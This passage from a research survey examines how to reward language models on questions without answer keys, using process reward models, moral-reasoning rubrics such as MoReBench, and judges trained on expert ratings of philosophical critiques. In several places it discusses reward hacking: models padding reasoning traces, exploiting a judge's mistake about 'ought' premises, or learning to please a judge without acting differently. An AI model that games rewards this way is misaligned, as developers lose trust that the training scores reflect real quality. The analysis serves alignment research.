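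*QUBRIC* designs the question and the rubric together. It uses key points from a stronger "teacher" model to rewrite vague prompts into specific scenarios. The rubric's criteria come from differences between the teacher's answers and those of the model being trained, so they target what that model still does badly. A final filter keeps only the questions the model can learn from. The trained model scored 5.5 points higher on ArenaHard than a version trained only to imitate example answers. Although its training data consisted of general instructions, it also gained an average of 6.3 points on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning.

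The hospital dilemma shows why scenarios help. Once the patients have ages and chances of survival, a verifier can check an essay's arithmetic, and the essay has to address what follows for these two people. People can still disagree about what matters, but that disagreement is separate from the facts. A scenario can also favor one answer. If the older patient were 95 and had a 5% chance of surviving, few people would defend flipping a coin, and a model trained on many such cases might learn that age always decides.

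The teacher is another source of bias. If its answers always favor the younger patient, criteria based on how they differ from a model's answers may also reward the model for reaching the teacher's conclusion. To reduce this risk, a developer could get the teacher's best case for each side before writing any criteria, then keep the criteria that both cases meet and that weak essays on either side fail.

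## Scoring the steps of reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. It could in principle penalise a false claim in an essay and still give credit for a sound reply to an objection. This seems well suited to questions without an answer key, since a step can be sound whichever conclusion it leads to. But most PRMs have been trained to judge steps using problems that do have an answer key.

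### Early methods

Developers first got step labels from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers read solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea), and stopped at the first mistake. The project collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

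The PRM learned to predict these labels, and a solution's score was the product of the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. When the PRM picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

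People rarely disagree about whether one line of algebra follows from another, so it matters little who labels it. In the hospital dilemma, a labeller would have to decide whether "each patient has an equal claim to be saved" is correct and reasonable, and someone who favours the younger patient might mark it negative. The neutral label only postpones the problem, because the developer must later count neutral steps as either good or bad, and so accept or reject every moral premise labelled neutral, which could be most of them.

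Human labels are also expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with automatic labels. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they had a model continue each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers against the key. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any does and 0 otherwise. They trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used its step scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school mathematics. When they used a reward model that scored whole solutions instead, it reached 81.8%.

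### Why automatic labels need a key

Suppose a model is halfway through an essay on the hospital dilemma. Of eight continuations from that point, four argue for the younger patient (A) and four for a coin flip (B). The model then adds the sound point that each patient could lose all the life they have left. Of eight new continuations, one argues for A and seven for B. The table shows the soft value of that step under three answer keys.

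| Conclusion that counts as right | Value before the step | Value after the step | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Either | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The label marks the same step as a serious mistake if the key is A and as progress if the key is B. A false step can also get a high value. If the essay had instead claimed that the older patient would probably die even with the bed, and seven of the eight continuations had then chosen A, that step would have had a value of 0.875 with A as the key. Accepting both conclusions removes the bias, but then every step has a value of 1.0, whether it is sound or false, and the PRM has nothing to learn.

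The hard label is 1 under either key in this example, because one continuation still reaches A. If the consideration had been strong enough to turn all eight continuations towards B, the hard label under key A would have been 0. The most persuasive arguments for the other side would therefore get the worst labels.

A developer could replace the answer key with a scorer that grades the reasoning in each finished continuation. A step's value would be the average grade of the continuations that follow from it, whatever they conclude. Any bias in the scorer would carry over to the labels. An essay with ten steps would also need 80 graded continuations.

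### Judges that explain their verdicts

Early PRMs gave a score without a reason. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. The model that solves the problems first learns to divide its reasoning into chunks that each have a single purpose, because splitting at line breaks often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. The researchers then sample 16 continuations after each chunk and compare their success rate with the rate one chunk earlier. In one version, they label the chunk positive if the new rate is more than a set fraction of the old one, such as 0.8. They train the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label.

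ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The best StepWiser judge scored 61.9, against 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same kind of label and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's process reward model. Both the written analysis and the reinforcement learning helped. With the ratio label, the full method scored 60.5, while a judge trained by reinforcement learning without the analysis scored 47.9.

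Written analyses could show a developer why a judge rejected a step, which would be valuable on disputed questions. But the judge is rewarded for matching labels that come from the key. Under key A, the consideration about losing all the life one has left cuts the success rate to a quarter of its earlier value, far below the 0.8 threshold, so it is labeled a mistake. The judge would then be rewarded for explaining why a sound consideration is wrong, and a fluent explanation might make the bias harder to notice.

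### Process reward models in 2026

Reliable step labels are still the central bottleneck, according to *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Process reward models (PRMs) have mostly been used for mathematics, code and tables, though *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes their growing use with agents that browse the web or write software. Newer PRMs also use more context. *GPRM* (2026), for example, scores each step using its own earlier scores and the steps that follow.

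Several new sources of labels still depend on an objective check. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge write a verdict on every step but rewards it only for judging the final answer correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) bases its process-level reward on critiques written by people and warns that the method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks.

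In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without an answer key or human labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability that a language model assigns to that sign. They score each step as the possible first error by adding the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after that step. The PRM learns to choose steps with high scores, which are calculated over several solutions at once to make the judgments more reliable. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. When used as a reward, it led to less reward hacking than a PRM trained on human labels, and one small mathematics model trained with it had 4% higher accuracy than when trained against the answer key.

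This is the most promising result for questions without an answer key, but all the tests were in mathematics. The score measures how well a step fits what the language model learned in pretraining. In algebra, a poor fit is a fair sign of a mistake. On a moral question, the model might mark a premise as an error because the premise is unusual or because the training text favored the opposite view. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models, and this method would turn those values into error labels.

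Deng and colleagues score reasoning steps using the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. A step gets a high score if the router favours some subnetworks strongly and steadily while the model processes it. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these scores helped models choose which step to rewrite, and it matched or beat two other automatic PRMs in all 30 comparisons. But all the tasks had checkable answers, and a model may well process a familiar bad argument more confidently than an unfamiliar good one.

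Step scoring may also work less well outside mathematics for reasons unrelated to values. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used reward models to pick the best of many answers in 14 subjects, including law and philosophy. Classifiers that scored steps did no better than those that scored whole solutions. The most reliable verifier was a judge that wrote an analysis of the whole solution, while one that wrote verdicts on each step was not competitive.

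Part of the explanation is that errors compound. If a checker passes each sound step 95% of the time, it passes a sound solution of 20 steps only about 36% of the time. Many PRMs also treat everything after the first mistake as wrong, so they fail a solution even if the mistake is later corrected. This could be a bigger problem for essays than for proofs, because a good essay often states a view in order to reject it. A step scorer that takes "perhaps old people simply matter less" as the writer's own claim would fail the essay for raising an objection.

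*VeriGate* (2026) points out that PRMs are also open to reward hacking. Without an answer key, developers would have no answer checker to combine with PRMs.

### Whether a step follows from earlier ones

A verifier can check some properties of a step, perhaps most obviously its logical connection to the previous step, without knowing which conclusion is right. *ContextPRM* (2025) scores the transition between one step and the next. Its labels mark a step as bad if it contains a factual error, misreads the problem, commits a fallacy such as a non sequitur, or goes off topic. On multiple-choice questions in nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy, weighting votes by its scores improved accuracy by an average of 6.5% over a plain majority vote, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier process reward model for several subjects.

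Every question in that test had an answer key, so the result shows that coherent reasoning tends to reach the examiner's answer. The labels were also stricter than earlier ones, with errors marked in 24.67% of the solutions previously treated as entirely correct. The earlier labels may have missed errors, or the new ones may be too harsh.

Moral arguments are harder to check for coherence because they often omit a premise. "Each patient could lose all the life they have left, so the doctors should toss a coin" follows only if equal potential losses create equal claims. A judge will supply this premise without noticing if it accepts it, but will call the step a non sequitur if it rejects it. Developers could reduce the problem by requiring essays to state their value premises, then checking only whether the conclusion follows from them. The rule about admissible perspectives would determine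 which premises an essay may use.

Judgments about whether a step contributes anything seem even less stable. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on models that search for documents before answering, compared its step labels with those of a frontier model. Agreement was high for steps that gave an answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.82) but barely better than chance for reasoning steps (0.12). The paper attributes this to the "inherent subjectivity" of judging whether a thought provides new, useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample and mattered little for that application, but they are most of what there is to score in an essay on a disputed question.

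*SARL* (2026) avoids such judgments by rewarding only the structure of the reasoning. The reward is higher for chains of thought whose parts form a "small-world" network, with tight clusters joined by short paths. Training with this reward, which needs no labels, raised a model's score from 29.91 to 40.26 on WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests. A reward for structure doesn't depend on the conclusion, so it should pass a conclusion-swap test fairly easily. But the essay that falsely claims the coin saves just as many years can have the same structure as an honest one, so developers would have to check facts separately.

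### Whether a source supports it

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, distinguish whether the supporting documents back a sentence from whether the sentence is true, two questions that verifiers often merge. In the paper's example, a document correctly says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, but an answer wrongly says that George Orwell wrote it that year. He wrote it in 1948. A sentence can also be true without support from the documents, for example when they are out of date.

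The researchers had annotators label each sentence first for support and then for truth, with a short explanation linking the two. A reward model trained to follow the same order was better at finding false sentences than an ordinary PRM. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false sentences it catches with the share of flagged sentences that are actually false, was 0.345, against 0.319 for the PRM and 0.256 for a reward model trained on whole answers. All three scores are low, out of a maximum of 1, partly because false sentences were rare in the data.

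This kind of check suits the factual parts of an open-ended question, but a source can't establish a value premise in the same way. Citing a philosopher who believes in equal claims shows that the view has a serious defender, which may help establish that it is admissible. But annotators who had to mark "both patients have an equal claim" as true or false would be recording their own values, so a developer would need to separate factual sentences from value premises before applying the truth label.

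### Whether it affects the conclusion

Sound reasoning steps are of little use to a reader if the model would have given the same recommendation without them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure the causal importance and sufficiency of a model's reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each token and make the model answer immediately. If its final answer is as probable at the start as after the full reasoning, the model had settled on that answer before it began reasoning. To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning and have a second model guess it, once with the question and once without. If both guesses match, the reasoning contains enough information on its own.

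In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for the final answer only. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. On the puzzles where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Adding the two measures to the reward improved both without changing accuracy.

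Neither calculation uses an answer key, so a developer could apply both to any essay that ends in a definite choice. They could detect a model that always chooses the younger patient and then writes a respectable justification, which a step scorer would miss. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, however, the answer reward kept the reasoning tied to correct answers. Without it, a model could score well with bad reasoning, since a false claim about survival can strongly influence its choice. It could also raise causal importance by giving its verdict only in the last line. The sufficiency measure might even favour one-sided essays, because an essay's conclusion is easier to guess when the other side is left out.

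Reasoning can also contradict the answer it is meant to support. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) describe a solution that calculated −11 but then gave the correct answer, 10. When they trained a model on problems with images, rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. That share was 46.8% when they added a process reward model (PRM) to the reward, and 54.7% when they had a language model rank the correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning.

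In the ranking method, the extra rewards for the correct solutions to a problem always average zero, so better-reasoned solutions gain what weaker ones lose. On disputed questions, a developer could rank essays arguing for conclusion A separately from those arguing for conclusion B, so that the judge's preference between the conclusions doesn't affect the rewards. But the best of four poor essays for A would then get the same reward as the best of four good essays for B.

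### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) tests whether a model's reasoning about a moral dilemma contains what experts consider essential. It applies a rubric to the reasoning as a whole instead of scoring each step. It is a benchmark, but developers could use its rubrics as rewards, as Gunjal and colleagues did with their medical rubrics. Its 1,000 dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal to how an AI agent should allocate scarce medicine. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

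The criteria cover five dimensions. The table's last column gives the average share of criteria that 14 models from 2025 satisfied in their thinking traces, the reasoning they write before a final response.

| Dimension | What the criteria ask for | Share of criteria | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% |
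| Logical process | Justified trade-offs between considerations | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Clear options and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical process, but the results for the individual models average 47.9%. By either figure, the models were worst at weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics or coding, which have answer keys.

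Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and the score is:

score = sum of (r × |weight|) ÷ sum of |weight|

The value of r depends on whether the reasoning satisfies the criterion. Reasoning satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. Suppose a rubric has weights of +3, +2 and −3, and the reasoning satisfies the first and third criteria. If r is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 otherwise, the score is (3 + 3) ÷ (3 + 2 + 3), or 0.75. This fits the 0 to 100 scale the paper describes. But the printed equation uses −1 for an unsatisfied criterion, which gives 0.5 here and a scale from −1 to 1.

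In several model families, smaller models outscored larger ones, probably because they wrote longer traces that mentioned more of the listed points. When a second version of the score corrected for length, most of the largest models scored highest in their families. Using the uncorrected score as a reward would encourage models to pad their traces.

The judge was GPT-OSS-120B. To test it, two experts independently graded three models' responses to 100 dilemmas, with good agreement (kappa 0.75). Measured against 7,176 of the experts' verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 score of 76.29 out of 100 in its worst category. The best judge tested, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, reached 77.46 at about 80 times the cost. Both judges made a fair number of errors, and an overall F1 score can't show whether those errors favoured one conclusion.

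A smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 examples in which a model must reason within one of five ethical theories. Models satisfied an average of 65.9% of the weighted criteria for Kantian deontology, which is based on duties, and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, which counts everyone's pleasure and pain. The averages were lower for Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), in which moral rules are agreements that benefit everyone who makes them. The paper suggests that models may know the first two theories better, but the theories had separate rubrics, so some rubrics may have been stricter. In either case, if a developer used the rubric scores as rewards and compared essays across theories, training could push a model towards Kant.

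### The swap test on 30 dilemmas

*MoReBench* includes something close to a conclusion-swap test. Six experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion to each of 30 two-option dilemmas. Five other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The rubric scores distinguished the three levels of quality. The two high-quality groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.56). The paper concludes that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

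That conclusion is too strong. A p-value of 0.56 means that if there were no real difference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 56% of the time. This is compatible with neutrality but doesn't establish it. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.09 to +0.05. If the true gap were 0.05, a test of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time. Even smaller gaps matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 330 essays per group if scores varied as much as they did here.

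Randomly assigning conclusions creates a more serious problem. Suppose the rubric for one dilemma favours acting by 0.3 and the rubric for another favours not acting by 0.3. Each would train a model to take a side. But the first group of experts argued for the favoured side in some dilemmas and the disfavoured side in others, so these biases tend to cancel out in the group averages. The comparison is therefore better at detecting differences between the two groups of writers than bias in the rubrics.

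A more informative test would measure the gap between the scores of opposing essays within each dilemma. Even a fair rubric would produce some gap, because two essays are never exactly equal, so researchers would also need pairs of strong essays that reach the same conclusion for comparison. If the gap were much larger for opposing essays than for agreeing ones, many of the rubrics would probably be biased toward one conclusion, which the published averages can't rule out.

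### A reward with a moral theory built in

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. The reward was the game's payoff plus half of a judge's score for the model's moral reasoning. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on its consistency with deontology, its quality, whether it supported the action, and whether it treated the moral question as a mere game.

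The second and third criteria could apply to any perspective, but the first favors one viewpoint. In the hospital dilemma, an essay that carefully counts years of life would lose marks for not reasoning from duties, even if it met every other criterion. An essay that argued just as carefully from equal claims would keep those marks. This may be a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a deontological model, and it is at least explicit, but calling the total a measure of reasoning quality would be misleading.

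Singh did not check the judge against human moral judgments, and notes that the trained model may drift towards the judge's moral priors. It could also learn habits that the judge rewards, such as hedging or naming ethical theories, without acting differently. On 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after this training. A reward for moral actions alone caused the same drop, so the reasoning score was probably not the specific cause. The two smaller models showed no such loss.

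To reward several perspectives, a developer could change the first criterion to whether the essay consistently applies the theory it adopts. A utilitarian essay would then have to count the effects on everyone, and a deontological one would have to apply its duties to both patients. The judge would need to be able to apply each theory about equally well, or essays based on the theories it applied best would still score higher.

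## Judging arguments instead of conclusions

A person grading a whole essay on a moral question may let their opinion of its conclusion influence the grade, even while trying to be fair to every theory. Judging how much one objection weakens one argument is a narrower task. Two people who disagree about rationing health care by age might still agree that a particular objection to it fails.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or to a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most philosophical questions fit this definition, while the question of whether a chemical causes cancer does not, because experiments could settle it. A conceptual question might have several defensible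 answers, or a single right answer that nobody can confirm.

Cooper and colleagues' main thesis is that an argument about an open-ended question is easier to evaluate, with less room for subjectivity, than a conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that it conflicts with common intuitions about sacrificing one person to save several, or that it breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. We don't know whether utilitarianism is true, but we can say that both objections are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them. The first concerns a more central problem for the theory, though it will always rely on intuition. The second is more difficult to dispute, but it hardly matters if Alice was only discussing finite cases. The force of an objection therefore depends largely on context, and Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to evaluate when the judge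 can see what they respond to.

The thesis has some informal support. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Cooper and colleagues also hold that evaluating arguments helps people move towards the right conclusions. They offer less evidence for this, mainly that people use arguments to reach conclusions. A developer who wants to reward good arguments needs both claims to be true.

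### How experts rate a critique

The dataset pairs positions with critiques that try to refute them. The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on each of the same seven dimensions, whereas in MoReBench experts wrote a separate rubric for each dilemma.

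| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
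| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The instructions to raters rule out several easy ways to earn credit. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" has no strength as a critique of dualism, because it appeals to authority without giving a reason. Merely expressing disagreement earns little, and asserting a point more confidently doesn't make it stronger. A critique also gets little credit for a "priced in" point, one that anyone who held the position would obviously already know and could accept.

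One objection in the hospital dilemma is that tossing a coin saves 10.5 fewer years of life on average. This seriously weakens the poor essay that claims the coin saves just as many years. The good essay for the coin already accounts for the objection by conceding the point and arguing that equal claims matter more. Supporters of either conclusion could agree on how to rate the objection against each essay. They would probably disagree about the objection that fairness can never justify losing ten years of life.

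Strength and centrality are often hard to separate. Suppose a critic shows that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a minor criterion. One rater might think the critique targets approval voting as a whole, and give it a centrality of 1.0 and a strength of 0.2. Another might think it targets the claim that approval voting satisfies the criterion, and give it a centrality of 0.2 and a strength of 1.0. The raters agree about how much the critique achieves, and both products are 0.2. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. To choose the overall score, raters start from the product and adjust it for things like insight, clarity and errors.

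To test a model as a judge, Cooper and colleagues mostly use the weighted pairwise ranking error. For every pair of critiques of the same position, they check whether the model and the expert rank the two in the same order. The pair adds nothing to the error if the orders match, the difference between the expert's two overall scores if they don't, and half that difference if the model's scores are tied. They average over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

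For example, suppose an expert gives three critiques 1.0, 0.3 and 0, and a model gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The model gets the first two in the right order. But it puts the worthless critique above the excellent one, which adds 1.0, and above the mediocre one, which adds 0.3. The error is 1.3 ÷ 3, or 0.43. With this weighting, reversing a good critique and a bad one adds far more to the error than reversing two that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43, where the expert's own order may be little more than noise. On the full dataset, random scores had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had an error of 0.080.

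### A mistake about "is" and "ought"

Many philosophers hold that no argument can reach a conclusion about what someone ought to do from purely descriptive premises. One position in the dataset is a purported counterexample. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, yet both premises appear to be purely descriptive.

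According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only that Aunt Dahlia has a certain belief, which even someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. This implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

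When asked to grade the first critique, Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The model acknowledged that the premise was grammatically descriptive, but wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and praised the critique for noticing this. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought.

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", and they differ only in the reasons they give. They would get equal credit under an answer key listing that conclusion, or from a judge that checked only whether the critic was right. A model could also learn to exploit Opus 4's mistake during training, because the bad critique resembles a familiar good one. If this judge provided the reward, the model could learn to object whenever a premise contains the word "ought".

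Letting models reason at length before grading made little difference in 2025. In ten comparisons of the same or a similar model with and without a thinking mode, some graded slightly better with it and some slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over well to philosophy. If so, the lack of an answer key affects the models that judge as well as the models they grade.

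### How far experts agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested how well raters agreed on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. At first nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings. They could revise a rating because of something they had learned about the critique, but not merely because others disagreed.

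The measure of disagreement was a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score. Individual raters were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average before discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards, while GPT-5 was 0.169 away. This comparison slightly favors the human raters, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. But people still agreed more closely on a larger set of 209 critiques, where no group discussion had aligned them. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

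Some of the early disagreement was just error. Cooper, who has rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, and this alone reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Large differences arose mostly because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Some raters had also misjudged by eye how many of a critique's claims were true, which was easy to correct.

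After the discussion, the vast majority of the large disagreements had narrowed to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still agreed closely on how strong the critique was. This is the most direct evidence for the thesis, but it comes from a single critique.

Three disagreements remained large. In one, each side found the other's interpretation implausible. Another was about a proposal for the state to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, and they could not agree how far a supporter of the proposal would already have taken that right into account.

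The last disagreement concerned the position that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Ratings of the critique's strength were 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. The raters differed over how compelling the comparison was, and a reader who already thinks that freedom means the absence of interference may not find it odd to call only the second person unfree.

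### Where the conclusion comes back in

The freedom example shows how a rater's own view can still affect a rating through their intuitions. The raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but Cooper and colleagues accept that the raters' own intuitions still influenced the ratings, and that people's intuitions are closely tied to their conclusions.

Raters may have to judge a conclusion more directly when a position depends on a disputed claim and the critique simply denies it. If an argument assumes that God exists, rating a critique that says God does not exist requires taking a view on the question. Under the rubric, raters score the correctness of an uncertain claim by how likely they think it is to be true, so an atheist and a believer who both follow the rubric perfectly will give different scores.

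Raters also have to decide how much background to assume. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby, and the critique is that an act can be wrong only if it harms a particular person. Many people find that principle attractive at first, so the critique is somewhat persuasive. But philosophers have raised serious problems for it, and a rater who considers these will score the critique lower. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on what it should be.

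They found these problems much less common than differences of interpretation, though other raters might have found otherwise. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and the other two are colleagues thanked in it. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. People who share interests and a style of argument can more easily agree on what a critique means and which objections are well known. A Catholic theologian and a disability-rights lawyer might have been left with more than three large disagreements about the hospital dilemma. Repeating the exercise with raters from opposing camps would be a much stronger test, particularly on critiques where they disagree about the conclusion.

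The dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques by August 2026, but it still depended heavily on Cooper, who had rated all but 16 of them (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Models now receive a score, which Epoch AI explains is the correlation between their overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a judge with perfect judgment would probably score about 85. The best models were still well below that, though the team expects them to start approaching the limit in about a year. A model that reached it would rate arguments about as these experts do, which is valuable if their judgment is good, but would be little evidence of how other informed people would rate the same arguments.

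### A judge trained on the ratings

Grading with a long chain of reasoning takes a lot of compute, and scores vary from one attempt to the next. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described a judge that rates a critique in a single step. The researchers ask Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, for one digit from 0 to 9. They average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than sampling one, so the same critique always gets the same rating. If the model gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 7.4.

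This also makes the judge easy to train, because experts supplied ratings for the critiques but few explanations. For each critique, the researchers spread the target over the digits in a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, r:

target(k) ∝ e^(−(k − r)² ÷ 2σ²)

loss = −Σ target(k) × log p(k)

p(k) is the probability the model gives to digit k, and σ sets the width of the curve. If σ were 1 and the expert's rating were 3, the target would be about 40% for 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, and 5% each for 1 and 5. Training directly on the average would have let the model match a middling rating by splitting its probability between 1 and 5. The bell curve prevents this, and it penalises near misses only lightly, which is sensible when the expert could easily have given a slightly different score.

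The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The fine-tuned judge ranked held-out critiques better than the original model on all five splits, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which graded with full reasoning. Three passes through the data were too few. On one split, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes and to 0.053 after twelve, although the longer run used only 262 critiques for training.

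Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had scored 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below. The original model gave them 0.72 on average and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above. After training, it scored none that high. For equally poor critiques written by people, the share fell from 10% to zero. This matters for training because a model trained to maximise a judge's scores will tend to produce whatever bad answers the judge overrates. The original model's scores for the model-written critiques may be somewhat inflated because the dataset's makers had used other judge models to select some of these critiques, including ones that those judges wrongly rated highly.

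The judge might have learned to recognise a model's style instead of a bad argument, a risk Cooper and colleagues had warned about. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. To check, the researchers tested the judge on rewritten critiques. Its ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the original model. In Mandarin translation, the judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. With twelve passes, which the researchers tested on only one split, its error in Mandarin was almost as low as in English.

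These tests rule out explanations that depend on exact wording, but not cues that survive a rewrite, such as a critique's length or the kind of objection it makes. A good further test would use pairs like the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia, which are similar in style and conclusion but differ in soundness.

A judge trained mostly on one expert's ratings will probably also learn her views where the experts still disagree. Cooper gave the critique about freedom an overall score of 0.35, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. If the judge copied her ratings, a model trained on its scores would learn to treat such comparisons as weak.

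Nobody has reported training a model to write arguments against this judge. The researchers name it as a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major problem. The 58 bad critiques are a milder test, because no model wrote them to fool this judge. A developer would also have to decide what to reward. The simple option is to reward a model for critiques that score well. Rewarding essays for surviving critiques is closer to the aim of producing good answers, but it could favor essays that commit to nothing, because they give critics little to attack.

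### What counts as a good argument

Theorists of argument have proposed more general standards than the seven dimensions for critiques. In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant that connects the two, backing for the warrant, a qualifier that limits the claim, and a rebuttal that deals with objections. Writers often leave out the warrant, such as the premise about equal claims that the case for the coin depends on. A judge that looks for the warrant is more likely to notice when it is missing.

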